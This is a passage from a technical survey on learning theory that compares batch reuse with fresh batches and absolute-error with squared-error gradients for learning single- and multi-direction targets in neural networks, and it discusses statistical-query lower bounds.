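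An experiment in the same paper used a more ordinary setup, in which a network of 1,024 ReLU units was trained on the squared error to learn H_3(u·x). When every step used the same data, the network reached a low test error from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. With a fresh batch of eight examples at each step, the hidden units did not begin to align with u, although training used many more examples.

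Dandi and colleagues observed the same difference after two steps. They trained a single ReLU unit on 15,000 examples with d = 5,000. On H_3, the unit became clearly correlated with u after two steps on the same batch, but showed no correlation when each step used a fresh batch. On H_4, neither method made progress in the few steps they ran, as their theory predicts for even targets. They also suggest that real data sets contain many near-duplicates, so a single pass may have some of the effects of reuse.

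Chen and colleagues close the remaining gap, for targets with s above 2, with a gradient-based method that perturbs the weights during training to strengthen the signal. The method can also reuse batches or transform labels. It finds u from about d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is larger, which matches the minimum for general queries up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with z²e^(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², as predicted. Previously, only a specialized matrix method, which does not train a network, had reached this rate for s above 2.

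### How the loss determines the queries

The gradient of the absolute error depends nonlinearly on the label, even if every example is fresh. If the network outputs a constant c, the label affects the gradient only through whether it is above or below c. Suppose the target is H_3(u·x), c = 0.82, and some parameter has ∂_j h(x) = x_i. The average derivative is then about −0.11u_i, which immediately reveals the direction u, whereas the same average for the squared error is zero.

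By varying c, a learner can find out how often the label falls into any interval, together with any function of the input. These intervals are enough to approximate every function of the label. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* that, for targets that depend on a few coordinates, gradients of the squared error are only as powerful as correlational queries, while gradients of the absolute error are as powerful as general statistical queries.

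Although absolute error is a common loss, the comparison lets the learner compute gradients of any differentiable model. It shows what information a loss makes available, but the gradients of an ordinary network with random initial weights may not provide the useful part.

### Several directions and the hard networks

The networks of 2020 depend on at least two directions, so the results for a single direction do not settle whether reuse makes them learnable. For targets with a fixed number of directions, Dandi and colleagues give a criterion. A direction v is hard if

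E[G(y)(v·x)] = 0

for every analytic function G of the label. If all relevant directions are hard, no fixed number of steps on the same batch of order d can find any of them.

Both hard families meet this condition. Changing the signs of two relevant coordinates leaves a parity-sign network's output unchanged but reverses both coordinates, so E[G(y)x_i] equals its own negative and must be zero. In the other family, rotating the hidden plane by 2π/ℓ leaves the label unchanged, so the rotation must also leave the vector E[G(y)x] unchanged. For ℓ ≥ 2, this is true only of the zero vector. Dandi and colleagues give the product z_1z_2z_3 as an example with a similar symmetry. Their theorem assumes smoother functions than ReLU networks, but the averages are also zero for ReLU units.

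With more steps, reuse might still find the plane. The terms in y² can contain a multiple of

E[y²xxᵀ]w = E[y²](w + Pw),

where P is the projection onto the plane. If this multiple is positive, the part of w inside the plane grows faster than the rest. It starts at a length of about √(2/d), or 0.045 for d = 1,000, and repeated growth by a constant factor would make it large after a number of steps proportional to log d. For parity-sign networks, the extra growth is weaker by a factor of 2/k. The same mechanism underlies the proofs for single directions with generative exponent 2.

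This argument is heuristic, and none of these papers proves that reuse learns either family. Their guarantees hold for a fixed target as d grows, whereas the lower bounds become superpolynomial only when the number of hidden units grows with d. In that case, a constant that depends exponentially on the target's complexity could dominate.

Other results suggest that targets with many directions can be hard to learn. Oko and colleagues consider sums of polynomials in d^γ directions, for any fixed γ > 0. Even for general queries, their bound implies a number of examples that can grow like an arbitrarily high power of d, depending on the choice of fixed-degree polynomials. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* finds that telling apart the individual directions of such a sum can also be much harder for efficient algorithms than the amount of information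 in the data would suggest.

Dandi and colleagues expect the lower bounds for general statistical queries to apply to gradient descent with batches of order d. For the 2020 networks, such bounds exist only when the labels are random. When labels are ±1, reusing batches gains nothing from higher powers of the label, because y² = 1 and y³ = y.

With exact labels, going beyond correlational queries does not guarantee success either. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, every step reused the same examples, so training could in principle use higher powers of the label, but the test error stayed high.
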